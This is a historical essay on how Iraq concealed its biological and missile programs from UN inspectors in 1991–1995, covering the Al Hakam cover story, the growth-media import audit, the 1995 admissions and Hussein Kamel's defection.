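The military institutes remained closed. American auditors found in 2000 that Russia was still refusing to let inspectors in, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Kelly thought that Biopreparat had been on the periphery of the program, which would mean that the visits had missed its center. He was also troubled that many of the directors who had done the illicit work still ran their institutes. In 2002 he wrote that Western specialists, influenced partly by politics, disagreed widely over whether the Russian program was still operating, dormant, or beyond revival.

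## How Iraq deceived inspectors from 1991 to 1995

Unlike Russia, which kept foreigners out of its military institutes, Iraq could not lawfully turn inspectors away, so it deceived them. In 1991 it secretly destroyed its biological weapons but kept the equipment and the scientists, and it prepared civilian explanations for what was left. It did not admit to an offensive program until 1 July 1995.

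According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history of the program by the UN body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, Iraq's most senior leaders decided after the war not to declare the program. They could not be sure what defectors had told the coalition, and they probably assumed inspectors knew about the equipment Iraq had imported. A denial would not have explained that equipment, so they also needed a cover story.

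### A program of ten people

Iraq first denied everything, then admitted only to defensive research. In formal declarations of May 1992 and March 1995, it claimed that ten people had done this research until autumn 1990. According to the United Nations' April 1995 report, Iraq maintained that they had worked only at Salman Pak and had produced ten papers on three kinds of bacteria.

Parts of this were true. The United Nations' October 1995 report, which summarizes what Iraq had conceded by then, puts the staff at ten at the end of 1985. Iraq left out the later growth, which brought the staff at Al Hakam alone to almost 60 by 1991. Two of the three bacteria were those Iraq had used in most of its biological weapons, so the research would have explained any traces of them that inspectors found at Salman Pak. Coalition bombing had also wrecked the site, which left inspectors little to check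 the story against.

Iraq also admitted working on the nerve agent VX but understated the size of the program. In March 1995 it declared that it had made VX only in the laboratory, between April 1987 and September 1988. Documents that UNSCOM obtained that August showed that the program had lasted from May 1985 to December 1990, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had produced VX on an industrial scale.

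While investigating the missile program, UNSCOM noticed that Iraq mostly admitted only what the inspectors could already show. This kept Iraq's concessions small, but each new admission proved that an earlier "full, final and complete disclosure" had been false.

### Silent staff and missing papers

Iraqi staff had to sign secrecy papers on pain of death, so a scientist who told the inspectors the truth was risking execution.

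The scientists also hid things from their own government out of fear. *Bulk BW Agents*, an annex to the findings of the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, describes one case. In 1991 the staff of Rihab Taha, a senior microbiologist in the program, left deactivated anthrax near a presidential palace at Radwaniyah, among barracks of the Special Republican Guard. They never declared it, mainly because they feared the regime would find out. ISG could not establish how many senior officials knew. If Iraq's leaders did not know, even an honest declaration from them would have omitted the anthrax.

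Iraq told inspectors that it had ordered the destruction of all its weapons documents in 1991. UNSCOM never found such an order, and doubted that any government would destroy the records of work that had cost billions of dollars. After Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, Iraq admitted that a "high authority" had told site directors in the summer of 1991 to pack their important documents for collection by the security organizations. The directors understood this to mean documents on production technology, which Iraq would have needed to restart the work. They received no written orders, and no receipts for the documents.

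Iraq sometimes supplied false papers as well, and admitted that it had "recreated" some documents about its imports.

### Secret destruction

In April 1991 Iraq denied having biological weapons, so it could not hand them over for supervised destruction without admitting that it had lied. Its leaders chose to destroy them in secret. Iraqi officials later gave different dates for the order, in May, June or July 1991, and claimed that it had been oral. After he defected, Hussein Kamel confirmed that he had given the order.

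Crews blew up the filled bombs at a firing range and dumped treated agent outside the fence at Al Hakam. They scrubbed the production buildings, replaced filters, repainted equipment, and broke up or burned items they could not clean. According to UNMOVIC, the crews finished before the first biological inspection team arrived in August.

Iraq's leaders destroyed what inspectors would recognize as weapons but kept the fermenters, which had civilian uses. The Soviet Politburo had made much the same choice in 1986.

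Later excavations confirmed much of Iraq's account of the destruction. In 1997 and 2003, crews at the firing range dug up the remains of about 128 of the 157 bombs that Iraq claimed to have filled and destroyed there. Two intact bombs held DNA from the anthrax strain that Iraq had declared. But no inspector had watched the destruction in 1991, so Iraq could also claim to have destroyed items that it had not.

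Iraq also used war damage to explain missing equipment. When UNSCOM asked about four machines for filling containers, Iraq replied that coalition bombs had destroyed them at Salman Pak. But it had no scrap to show, and it had earlier declared that it moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the bombing and lost none of it there.

Even supervised destruction helped hide the biological program. In September 1991, UN inspectors at Al Muthanna watched Iraqis destroy 36 or 37 empty bombs. The inspectors did not know that Iraq had designed them for biological agents. Iraq had listed its biological bombs and warheads as chemical ones, so inspectors who checked them against its chemical declarations would have found nothing missing. When Iraq admitted in August 1995 that some of those munitions had been biological, UNSCOM also had to discard its material balance for chemical weapons.

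### The missile count

Iraq could hide weapons it still had by claiming to have destroyed them in secret. It had to explain what became of each of the 819 missiles it had imported. In March 1992 it told UNSCOM that it had secretly destroyed 89 of them the previous summer, when it had destroyed only 83.

UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had probably added the extra six to hide undeclared tests and its engine-building. If Iraq had used up six imported missiles in that work and left them out of its declaration, the total would have been 813, and inspectors would have asked about the rest. If it had declared the tests, they would have asked what it was testing, which included the engines. By counting the six as destroyed, Iraq brought the total back to 819.

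A material balance can show that a missile is missing, but not that its owner has recorded it under the wrong heading, because the total stays the same. To find the error, inspectors needed independent evidence of how many missiles Iraq had destroyed, which they lacked because Iraq had destroyed the missiles in secret.

The deception worked for three years. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that it had accounted for all 819 missiles, and that Iraq had failed to build complete missile systems itself. UNSCOM already had information contradicting Iraq's denial that it had experimented with a more powerful fuel, but treated this mainly as a question about how advanced Iraq's technology was, since its missile total was correct. After Iraq admitted in August that it had built and tested engines, UNSCOM reported that it no longer had a firm basis for counting Iraq's missiles.

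### Blocking inspectors and moving equipment

Iraq confronted inspectors most openly over its nuclear program. According to UNSCOM's chronology, Iraqi officials fired warning shots in late June 1991 to keep inspectors from intercepting vehicles carrying calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. In September another team found many documents about Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials seized some of them. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, the officials would not let them leave with it, and the team spent four days in a Baghdad parking lot. Iraq let the team leave with the documents after the Security Council threatened to enforce its demands.

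Obstruction of this kind gained Iraq a few hours or days, but inspectors could tell from it that they had found something important. Iraq had no convincing civilian explanation for a convoy of calutrons, but it did have one for fermenters, so it could leave them in place and let the inspectors in. In an April 1995 report, UNSCOM credited Iraq with full cooperation in setting up the monitoring system, but also concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had made biological agents for weapons.

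Iraq also moved biological equipment between inspections without declaring it, so successive teams' findings did not match. After the inspections of autumn 1991, for example, it moved fermenters and tanks to Al Hakam from Fudaliyah, a research center where it had made aflatoxin. An inspector who found a discrepancy could not easily tell whether Iraq had moved something or an earlier team had miscounted.

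Tags and cameras made it harder for Iraq to deceive inspectors. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Robinson, 2007), a chronology of the inspections, describes a team that visited 31 biological sites in May and June 1994 and tagged and photographed 330 pieces of equipment. In the summer of 1995, monitors at two chemical sites noticed that Iraqis had moved and used four tagged items without permission. Cameras also showed staff at missile plants still running machines that UNSCOM had ordered them to stop using. But monitors could only follow equipment from the day they tagged it, so a tag could not show what a fermenter had made in 1990.

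### How Al Hakam became a feed plant

Iraq chose the site for Al Hakam in March 1988. The designers copied Al Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, by placing the buildings far apart and separating research from production. The plant began making agents for weapons in the spring of 1989.

Iraq kept foreign suppliers away from Al Hakam. When it ordered a large fermenter from abroad, it gave the delivery address as Al Latifiyah, a nearby petrochemical project site. Iraqi officials later said that the building at Al Hakam had not been ready. UNMOVIC accepted that Iraq had planned to test the fermenter at Al Latifiyah first, but noted that the arrangement would also have kept foreign technicians out of Al Hakam. The supplier's government refused an export license, and the fermenter never arrived.

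The veterinary laboratory at Al Kindi had supplied Al Hakam's main production line, so anyone who traced Iraq's purchases of fermenters would have ended up at Al Kindi or Al Latifiyah. This may help explain why Western analysts wrongly suspected those two sites before the war and missed Al Hakam, which therefore escaped bombing. The analysts could also have had other reasons.

In April 1991 Saddam Hussein approved Al Hakam's conversion to making animal feed and bacterial insecticides. The next month Iraq declared the plant to UNSCOM, listing it among civilian sites that had fermenters or worked with microbes. It said the plant was meant to make vaccines or single-cell protein, an animal feed made from yeast or other microbes. Iraq thus gave the inspectors an innocent explanation for the buildings before they had seen them.

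UNSCOM first visited Al Hakam in September and October 1991. The Iraqis claimed that the plant had worked only on protein since 1989. They showed the team research reports from the early 1980s, which had probably come from Al Taji, where Iraq really had run a small protein plant. The inspectors were not convinced, and wrote that Al Hakam might have been the planned next stage of a weapons program. In April 1992 the Iraqis said instead that work on protein production had started in mid-October 1991, about two weeks after the inspectors had left.

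Iraq then made the cover story partly true. Al Hakam produced about 20 tonnes of protein between 1992 and 1994, mostly from brewery waste, and 40 to 50 tonnes of biopesticide a year from 1993 to 1995. Its staff grew to 210. Workers built a hall for a fermenter more than a hundred times larger than the one used in trials.

UNMOVIC suspected that the expansion was part of the deception, because it gave the staff practice with large equipment and a reason to keep the site. It also thought Iraq might have meant to make civilian goods there until it wanted weapons again, much as the Soviet Union had planned to use its standby plants. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had developed the protein project to hide evidence, save the plant from destruction and keep its expertise.

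### What did not fit the story

Taha, who became the plant's director in 1992, told inspectors that Iraq needed at least 200,000 tonnes of single-cell protein a year. The planned fermenter would have made about 500 tonnes. Tankers had to carry brewery waste to a remote site, although some breweries had the equipment to dry it themselves. The project was under the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran Iraq's weapons programs, rather than the Ministry of Agriculture.

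This showed that Al Hakam was a poor business, but governments often pay for uneconomic factories, especially under sanctions. UNSCOM's April 1995 report lists better evidence, most of it from the plant's design and construction.

The building that Iraq called an animal house had an expensive system to filter the air going in and out. Iraq said this was to stop animal diseases from spreading. Animals in a feeding trial do not need such protection, but the filters would be very useful in experiments with infectious agents. A potential supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, it said that page had been lost.

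The plant's three areas were spread across a site of about 3 by 6 kilometers, a layout that suited dangerous or military work but was inconvenient for a feed factory. Iraq claimed it had planned one of the largest protein plants in the world, but could not produce any public announcement of the project. No foreign contractor or supplier had ever visited.

Iraq had also falsified an end-user certificate, the statement in which a buyer tells the exporting country who will use the goods and where. The certificate named another site and another organization as the destination of a fermenter meant for Al Hakam. This was probably the most telling clue because the falsification was deliberate, whereas a page can be lost by accident and a scattered layout can protect any factory from air raids. Even so, it did not show what Iraq meant to make with the fermenter.

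The filters were more revealing at Al Hakam than they would have been at a Soviet institute, where the closed legend would have explained them. Iraq had admitted to defensive research only at Salman Pak and claimed that Al Hakam made only feed and similar goods, so it had no good explanation for the filters. Declaring Al Hakam a defensive laboratory would have made them easier to explain, but it would also have given UNSCOM a strong reason to examine the plant as part of a weapons program.

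The biopesticide raised further doubts because, when UNSCOM sampled it in 1995, laboratories found that the bacteria in nearly all the samples lacked the gene that makes them poisonous to insects. UNMOVIC later suggested that the bacteria might have lost the gene during production, in which case the staff may have been trying and failing to make a real pesticide. A scientist at Tuwaitha, the research center that tested the batches for Iraq, had also found many of them too weak to use.

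### The 1994 inspection

In April 1994, by contrast, a team of 21 inspectors reported that Al Hakam could not make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment. This account comes from former UNSCOM official Tim Trevan's 1999 book *Saddam's Secrets*, as relayed by Guthrie and Robinson. In the same report, the team cleared three vaccine plants, including Al Daura, where Iraq had made botulinum toxin in 1990. The team recommended further monitoring but concluded that UNSCOM already knew everything important about Iraq's biological work. Some members of the team were furious, as were UNSCOM's own biological analysts.

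Trevan wrote after Iraq had admitted the program, when it was easy to see who had been right. At the time, an inspector trained in a Western laboratory could reasonably take the lack of containment as evidence against weapons work, because such a laboratory would not grow anthrax in bulk without elaborate protection for its workers and neighbors. The inspectors' mistake was to assume that Iraq would follow the same safety rules, when it had made thousands of liters of agent at Al Hakam without that protection.

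Some inspectors thought Al Hakam had too little containment for a weapons plant, while others thought it had more than an animal feed plant would need. Both groups could describe the buildings accurately and still disagree about their purpose.

The team was also asking different questions from UNSCOM's analysts, who wanted to know why Iraq had built Al Hakam and what had happened there before the war. The team mainly had to check Iraq's latest declarations and prepare for monitoring, so it looked mostly at what each site contained and could do in 1994. It visited 30 sites in 19 days, which left little time to study the history of any of them. Taha had also repeatedly failed to report all the sites and equipment that Iraq was supposed to declare, so inspectors lacked a reliable list.

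UNSCOM kept investigating, and in December 1994 it started intensive inspections of ten priority sites, searching for records and undeclared equipment. From April to October 1995, its monitors visited Al Hakam more than 20 times. The plant really did make feed and pesticide, and its staff had cleaned it four years earlier. UNSCOM based its April 1995 warning largely on import records and information from suppliers. In 1996, after Iraq had admitted dumping its stocks, inspectors found anthrax spores in samples from the waste ground just outside the plant's fence.

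## How growth-media imports exposed Iraq's biological weapons

By 1994 UNSCOM's inspectors knew Al Hakam's buildings well, but they could not show what Iraq had made there before the war. That autumn they turned to Iraq's purchases. Iraq had needed growth media for everything it produced and had bought them abroad, so some of the records were outside the country, where Iraqi officials could not destroy them.

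*Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, an account of the inspections, describes visits to nearly eighty facilities, including drug plants, university laboratories, breweries and dairies. In several years, the inspectors found "only shreds of hard evidence".

### Tracing the purchases

UNSCOM began by reviewing everything it had learned from inspections, talks with Iraqi officials, and cooperating governments. According to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes UNSCOM's reports, the analysts tried to draw up a material balance for equipment and growth media. For the media, they had to find out how much Iraq had bought, how much its hospitals could have used, and how much was still in the country. Iraq would have to explain any purchases that hospital use and remaining stocks didn't account for.

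The buyer was the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID). It officially belonged to the Ministry of Trade, but its staff worked for the Technical Research Centre, which took over the biological program in 1987. UNMOVIC quotes an Iraqi directive of January 1986 stating that TSMID "will be the civilian cover" for the center. The cover hid the real customer from foreign suppliers but worked less well against inspectors, who could ask about all of TSMID's orders at once after they had identified it.

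Iraq also tried to hide the payments. In 1991, inspectors visiting the Rafidain Bank found signs that Iraqis had burned financial records just before the visit. TSMID paid for many small orders by sending money to an Iraqi embassy, which wrote the supplier a check, and the share of purchases paid for this way grew between 1987 and 1990. Letters of credit (bank guarantees of payment) covered larger orders, but Iraq did not hand over a ledger of them until 2002. UNMOVIC worked out from gaps in the serial numbers that 139 entries were missing.

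UNSCOM therefore wrote to a handful of other governments in December 1994 to ask about sales of biological materials to Iraq, according to a *New York Times* investigation reported by the Jewish news agency JTA. Intelligence experts told the newspaper that Israel had responded with copies of documents, which recorded that the British company Oxoid sold Iraq 10 tons of growth media in the 1980s.

Israel had an interest in exposing Iraq, so Iraq could easily have dismissed an accusation from Israeli intelligence. But UNSCOM could check sales records against the seller's books or the drums in Iraqi warehouses, no matter who had supplied the records.

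In January 1995 the Australian inspector Rod Barton showed four Iraqi generals and scientists in Baghdad two papers documenting about 10 tons of purchases from a British company, presumably the same sales, and asked whether the papers refreshed anyone's memory. "They went ashen," he recalled in *How Iraq's Biological Weapons Program Came to Light* (Broad and Miller, 1998), a *New York Times* article. Barton was bluffing, since the papers proved only that Iraq had bought a lot of nutrients and he had no other evidence with him.

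The bluff took advantage of Iraq's habit of admitting only what inspectors could already show. In a column in The Spokesman-Review, Ekeus gave the example of Iraqi officials who told inspectors that they had never experimented on primates. When the inspectors pointed to cages containing animal hair, the officials said they had planned to use the cages for medical research. This habit meant that officials had to guess how much the inspectors could prove, and Barton's two papers suggested that UNSCOM might have the rest of the order book.

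JTA also reported that without the Israeli documents UNSCOM might have had to clear Iraq. This is hard to judge, but it probably overstates the documents' importance. The autumn review had already strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion of Al Hakam before the letters went out, and 10 tons turned out to be only about a quarter of what Iraq had imported in 1988.

### Counting the drums

UNSCOM also had to find out what was left in Iraq. In December 1994 it began auditing the ten sites where Iraq's declarations differed most from earlier inspectors' findings. According to the United Nations' April 1995 report, the teams examined records at the organizations that imported and maintained equipment, and questioned staff about the old military program. FAS reports that UNSCOM interviewed more than 50 Iraqis after the autumn review. The work took so many people that UNSCOM could do it at only a few sites.

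Monitors found about 22 tonnes of unused media at several sites, still in large drums. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a former inspector who helped run the monitoring, describes the find in a paper summarized in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. The drums let inspectors confirm the import without relying on any intelligence service. If Iraq had destroyed all the media along with the weapons in 1991, inspectors would have had no drums to examine, but Iraq would have had to account for 39 missing tonnes instead of 17.

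### How long the hospitals would have taken

TSMID imported nearly 39,000 kg of growth media in 1988. Iraq said TSMID had been acting for the Ministry of Health, whose hospital laboratories grow bacteria from patients' samples to identify infections. But by Iraq's own declarations, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year in total between 1987 and 1994.

Iraq declared that its hospitals used 200 kg of growth media a year. At that rate, the 39,000 kg it imported in 1988 would have lasted 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four to five years. The hospitals would have used at most 1,000 kg in that time, leaving at least 38,000 kg past its guarantee.

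The weak point in this sum is the 200 kg, since UNSCOM itself called Iraq's figures for hospital use imprecise and changing. The hospitals may have needed more. Zilinskas, a former inspector in Iraq, told CNN in 1998 that the country needed perhaps one ton a year. Hansard (1998) lists the licences Britain granted for exports of growth media to Iraq after the war, most of them for aid agencies or cholera control. The largest, from July 1997, covered 1,671 kg for hospital laboratories. A licence doesn't prove that a sale took place, and this one expired before the goods were shipped, so Britain had to reissue it. A hospital system rebuilding its stocks may also order more than it uses in a year. Even so, these figures are useful upper estimates.

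| Assumed hospital use per year | Basis | How long 39,000 kg would last |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | Iraq's declarations | 195 years |
| About 1,000 kg | Zilinskas's estimate | 39 years |
| 1,671 kg | Largest British licence | 23 years |

The "195 years" figure is therefore uncertain, but even under the most generous assumption, the supply would have lasted more than four times as long as the guarantee.

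### The wrong media in the wrong packages

UNSCOM also looked at what kinds of media TSMID had bought. Hospitals use many kinds, but TSMID had bought only a few in bulk, and not the ones hospitals use most often. Those it bought were suitable for growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and produce botulinum toxin, and Iraq admitted that its "defensive" researchers at Salman Pak had worked on both.

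The packages were also too large for diagnostic use. Growth media spoil quickly once opened, so manufacturers normally sell them to diagnostic laboratories in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg. TSMID's came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. By Iraq's own figures, one 100 kg drum would have supplied every hospital in the country for six months, and most of it would have spoiled long before then.

The health ministry's own purchases are harder to reconcile with an innocent explanation than the drums alone, since a thrifty official might buy in bulk or a careless one might order the wrong size. The ministry's import division went on buying small packs throughout the period. Only months after TSMID had bought 2¼ tons of two particular media, the division ordered a few kilograms of the same two. Its buyers evidently did not regard TSMID's stock as theirs, and may not have known that it existed.

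None of these three comparisons depends on how much the hospitals used in a year, so Iraq could not have changed their results by revising that figure.

### Iraq's explanations

Iraq first said that the purchase had been a one-off mistake in the amount and the packaging. But UNSCOM had information that Iraq had bought more media in 1989 and 1990, and inspectors found additional large packages in the country. Iraq was unlikely to have ordered more the next year if it had realized that it had bought decades' worth by mistake.

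Iraq also had to explain the 17 tonnes that inspectors could not find. It claimed that it had sent them to hospitals in 1989, still in their original drums, and that rioters had destroyed them all, along with the records of who had received them, in the unrest after the Gulf War. The unrest was real, so some losses were plausible, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Concealing Biological Arms Effort, U.N. Says* reported that UN officials called Iraq's excuses "lame" and "a joke".

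The details of the riot story made it much less believable. Iraq said it had sent none of the media to regions that later stayed calm, including Baghdad. So in 1989 its officials would have had to send 17 tonnes, or 85 years of the country's declared use, only to places where riots broke out two years later. That much would have filled 170 to 680 drums, depending on their size, and Iraq could not show inspectors a surviving one. It also never replaced the hospitals' losses, although it still had tonnes of the same media in good condition.

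The two explanations did not fit together well either. If the media were the wrong types in the wrong packages, officials had little reason to send 17 tonnes of them to hospitals a year later.

To support its story, Iraq gave UNSCOM documents that seemed to show a Ministry of Health store receiving the media and passing some on to regional health centers. It later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents, and said the originals had all been destroyed, misplaced or lost. Recreating lost records can be innocent, but an honest official would normally disclose it when handing them over. The admission left Iraq with no written evidence that the media had ever reached a hospital.

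### Different totals, and who sold what

Published accounts give different figures for the imports. The *Los Angeles Times*, reporting Ekeus's findings in February 1995, put them at 33 tons in 1988 and 1989, and CNN's 1998 report gave 34. Both figures may come from earlier, incomplete counts. UNSCOM's April figure of nearly 39 tonnes covered only 1988. Kraatz-Wadsack gives 42 tonnes for everything Iraq imported before 1991, probably because she added about 3 tonnes for the later purchases. Subtracting the same 22 tonnes of unused media from her total leaves 20 tonnes missing instead of 17.

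The missing 17 tonnes are easy to confuse with the 17,750 kg of growth media that the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, lists among the items UN inspections destroyed. Inspectors could only have destroyed media they had found, so the 17,750 kg must have come mainly from the stock still in Iraq.

Little is publicly known about the suppliers. The reports attribute about 10 tons to Oxoid but date its sales only to the 1980s, so some of that amount may not have been part of the 1988 import. UNMOVIC deliberately left the names of supplier countries and companies out of its history, so the history does not identify who sold the other 29 tonnes or so. The sales are not evidence that Oxoid knew what Iraq was doing, because laboratories everywhere buy growth media and TSMID existed to make Iraq's orders look like ordinary trade.

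UNSCOM never had all the supplier data it wanted. In January 1999 it reported to the United Nations that several governments had still not answered its questions about Iraq's foreign purchases. Governments may be slow to investigate sales that could embarrass them or their companies, but Israel had no such reason to withhold records of a British company's sales.

### Other purchases Iraq could not explain

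TSMID had also bought the four filling machines that Iraq said coalition bombs had destroyed. Iraq acknowledged the purchase only after inspectors produced evidence. It said the machines were for a pesticide project at Salman Pak, though it had never mentioned pesticides in its declarations about that site. Iraq gave the same explanation for a dryer bought in 1989. UNSCOM's experts thought the dryer's specifications suited weapons much better than pesticide.

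A foreign supplier told UNSCOM that TSMID had tried to order strains of anthrax known to be well suited to weapons. Iraq flatly denied it. Vaccine researchers may have good reasons to want dangerous strains, and Iraq could have given such a reason. Denial was riskier because the supplier had already confirmed the attempted order.

Each of these orders was weaker evidence than the missing media, because UNSCOM had no total to compare it with. But together they covered the main stages of making a weapon, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had obtained or tried to obtain everything it needed to produce biological agents.

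### The admission of 1 July 1995

UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995, and Iraq again denied everything. Ekeus briefed the Security Council behind closed doors on 27 February. Wright (1995) reported that the program had worked on cholera, tuberculosis and plague, none of which Iraq later admitted to producing. The growth-media purchases were much better evidence that Iraq had grown microbes in bulk than of which microbes it had grown.

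In March, Iraq submitted a new "full, final and complete disclosure" that still described ten people doing defensive research. UNSCOM thought it so far from the evidence that checking it would be pointless. On 10 April the UN circulated UNSCOM's report, which included the growth-media figures and warned of a "high risk" that Iraq had produced biological agents. When Ekeus visited Baghdad at the end of May, Iraqi officials refused to meet the biological experts he had brought.

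Iraqi officials were holding out for the bargain that Tariq Aziz had proposed, in which Iraq would address its biological program if the other weapons files were closed. In June, Ekeus told the Council that UNSCOM had achieved most of what it needed on chemical weapons and missiles, but that Iraq had still not disclosed its biological program. According to the United Nations' October 1995 report, Aziz said on 30 June that his government found Ekeus's statement positive enough to address the biological issue.

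The next day Iraq admitted in a short oral statement that it had run an offensive program from April 1986 to September 1990 and produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. JTA names Rihab Taha as the official who made the admission. Iraq still denied having put any agent into a weapon.

The growth media clearly contributed to Iraq's confession but did not force it alone. Iraq had held out for more than five months after Barton showed his two papers. By June it seems to have decided that its denials were delaying the end of sanctions and that admitting production might help get them lifted. Aziz called biology the one significant issue still outstanding, but Iraq was also hiding its work on VX and missile engines, which UNSCOM did not yet know.

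Iraq's admission closely matched what UNSCOM could prove. Iraq admitted production, which the missing media pointed to, but denied filling any bombs, which the media gave no evidence about either way.

### What the missing media could not show

The balance proved only that Iraq's account of its media was false. Production was the best explanation for the missing 17 tonnes, but the media might have spoiled, or Iraq might have dumped them to avoid awkward questions. The April report's phrase "high risk" allowed for such possibilities. FAS quotes a 1996 UNSCOM report that describes the conclusion reached before February 1995 as "unequivocal" and as covering weapons as well as production. UNSCOM knew the answer by 1996 and may have remembered being surer than it was. It also had other evidence by then, including the interviews.

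The balance was a poor guide to how much anthrax or toxin Iraq had made. Iraq later said that in 1989 Al Hakam had used much of its anthrax capacity to grow a harmless relative of the bacterium for weapons tests. This substitute also consumed media, as did any failed batch. An inspector with only the purchase records could not have told how much of the media had gone into anthrax and how much into the substitute.

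The UN had published the amount of missing media in April, so Iraq knew what total its next declaration had to reach. In the second half of July, it wrote a draft that accounted for the media as nutrients used in production. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted both its production and its consumption figures until they matched the missing amount. Iraq could do this because the inspectors did not know how many batches it had made or how much media each had used. Many different production histories at Al Hakam could therefore explain the same 17 tonnes.

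Once Iraq knew UNSCOM's total for its growth-media imports, a declaration that matched it was no longer evidence of honesty. UNSCOM needed evidence that Iraq had not been able to prepare, such as production records from the time or unrehearsed accounts of individual batches from staff. It never got enough of either to present a biological material balance to the Security Council, even in 1999. Publishing the total was still worthwhile because it showed the Council why UNSCOM rejected Iraq's denials.

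An UNSCOM team went to Baghdad to review the July draft and noticed that Iraq had left out whatever might reveal filled weapons or a connection with the military. The team strongly advised the Iraqis not to submit the document. Their full, final and complete disclosure, submitted on 4 August, gave much the same account. UNSCOM still considered it a breakthrough, because Iraq had now acknowledged in writing that the program was offensive. Thirteen days later, after Hussein Kamel had fled to Jordan, Iraq withdrew the disclosure and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads.

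## Hussein Kamel's defection and the search for hidden records

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run all of Iraq's banned weapons programs for long periods. When he fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq withdrew the account of its biological program that it had given two weeks earlier and led inspectors to more than half a million pages of hidden records. Officers of the unit that guarded Saddam had been keeping those records, so UNSCOM began to investigate the security services. Iraq resisted, and the dispute lasted until the inspectors left in December 1998.

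### August 1995

The dates in the table come from the United Nations' October 1995 report, except the date of Ekeus's meeting with Kamel, which comes from UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), a record of their conversation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 August | Iraq gives Ekeus a disclosure that admits making biological agents but denies filling any weapons |
| 7 August | Tariq Aziz confirms that Iraq will end cooperation on 31 August unless the Security Council moves to ease sanctions; Kamel leaves Baghdad |
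| 10 August | Ekeus passes the ultimatum to the Council |
| 13 August | General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, invites Ekeus back and accuses Kamel of hiding information |
| 14 August | Aziz drops the deadline |
| 17 August | Iraq withdraws the disclosure and admits filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads |
| 18–19 August | Iraq admits building and testing its own missile engines |
| 20 August | Rashid directs Ekeus to a farm where the records are stored |
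| 22 August | Ekeus questions Kamel in Amman |

Kamel crossed the border at night with his brother and their wives, both daughters of Saddam. Woods, Palkki and Stout, who edited a volume of Saddam's taped conversations, write that Saddam learned of the escape when he woke. A Republican Guard commander Saddam telephoned around noon recalled hearing only "screaming, cursing, and insults".

On 17 August Iraqi officials said that crews had filled 100 bombs with botulinum toxin, 50 with anthrax and 16 with aflatoxin, and had divided the 25 warheads among the same three agents. Iraq had kept these weapons ready at four places throughout the Gulf War. (Its later account of the destruction gives 157 bombs instead of 166.)

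### Why Iraq moved first

Iraq made these admissions before any inspector had spoken to Kamel. According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), American, British and Jordanian intelligence agents also questioned him, and Iraqi officials could not know what he was telling them. The officials had been admitting only what inspectors could already prove, but this no longer helped them because they had to assume that inspectors could soon prove almost everything Kamel knew. By speaking first, they could at least take credit for volunteering the information.

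A January 2006 CIA review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained and Time quoted, similarly concluded that Iraq had found widespread deception untenable under sanctions and had switched to disclosure.

The defection also let Iraq's leaders blame Kamel for the concealment. Rashid claimed that Kamel had ordered technical staff to hide information from the inspectors and not to tell Rashid or Aziz. *The Political Scene* (1995), in the oil newsletter MEES, called this account unconvincing, and Rashid was a poor witness because he had played a leading role in the weapons programs himself.

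Iraq's intelligence service worried more about a coup. In its *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service* (29 August 1995), a committee accused King Hussein of Jordan of persuading both Kamel and the Americans that Kamel could replace Saddam. It also listed Kamel's offenses, including building uneconomic bridges and trying to abolish employee sign-in sheets. The report does not mention inspectors or Kamel's knowledge of banned weapons, perhaps because the committee's job was to judge foreign intentions. But its members clearly expected the United States to use people close to Saddam against him, and that fear is relevant to how Iraq later treated inspectors who wanted to enter the offices of his security services.

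Disclosure did not bring Iraq the sanctions relief it wanted. On 21 August 1995, MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* reported that an end to the oil embargo now looked less likely. Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* describes how new revelations made other governments less willing to lift sanctions, while continued denial also kept the sanctions in place.

### The boxes in the chicken house

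On 20 August, at the end of his visit, Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had given him a lot of new information but not one document to check it against. Soon afterwards, Rashid suggested that Ekeus stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that Rashid said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the team found metal and wooden boxes packed with papers, microfiches, computer diskettes, videotapes and photographs, as well as some banned missile parts.

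Most of the pages concerned the nuclear program, though many dealt with chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. The boxes held nothing from the archives of the Military Industrialization Commission's headquarters or the Ministry of Defense, though statements by senior Iraqi officials suggested that those archives were still intact.

Kamel told the inspectors that the story of documents hidden on his farm was a joke. A person quoted in the Los Angeles Times did not believe the story either, and thought that Iraq wanted to "undermine his usefulness to us". This is plausible, because Kamel had less to offer once the inspectors had the records. Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003) claims that he smuggled out tons of documents, but the UN reports do not mention this, and he answered the inspectors' questions from memory.

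According to the United Nations' October 1996 report, Iraq kept changing its explanation of how it had learned about the boxes. Officials first said a girlfriend of Kamel's had told the government the day before the handover. In July 1996 the farm's manager said he had told the Special Security Organization, one of Saddam's main security services, ten days before the handover. The next month Iraq admitted it had made up the girlfriend and instructed its representative to mislead UNSCOM, to keep inspectors from looking further into the security services.

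If the manager was telling the truth, the government had ten days to sort the boxes. Iraq also said that it had burned the rest of the hidden records at another farm a few days before 20 August. UNSCOM had evidence against even this version, so the dates are uncertain. But the inspectors clearly had only what Iraq had chosen to give them. They could trust the papers where these contradicted Iraq's declarations, since Iraq had no reason to forge evidence against itself, but the lack of a record in the boxes did not prove that something had never happened.

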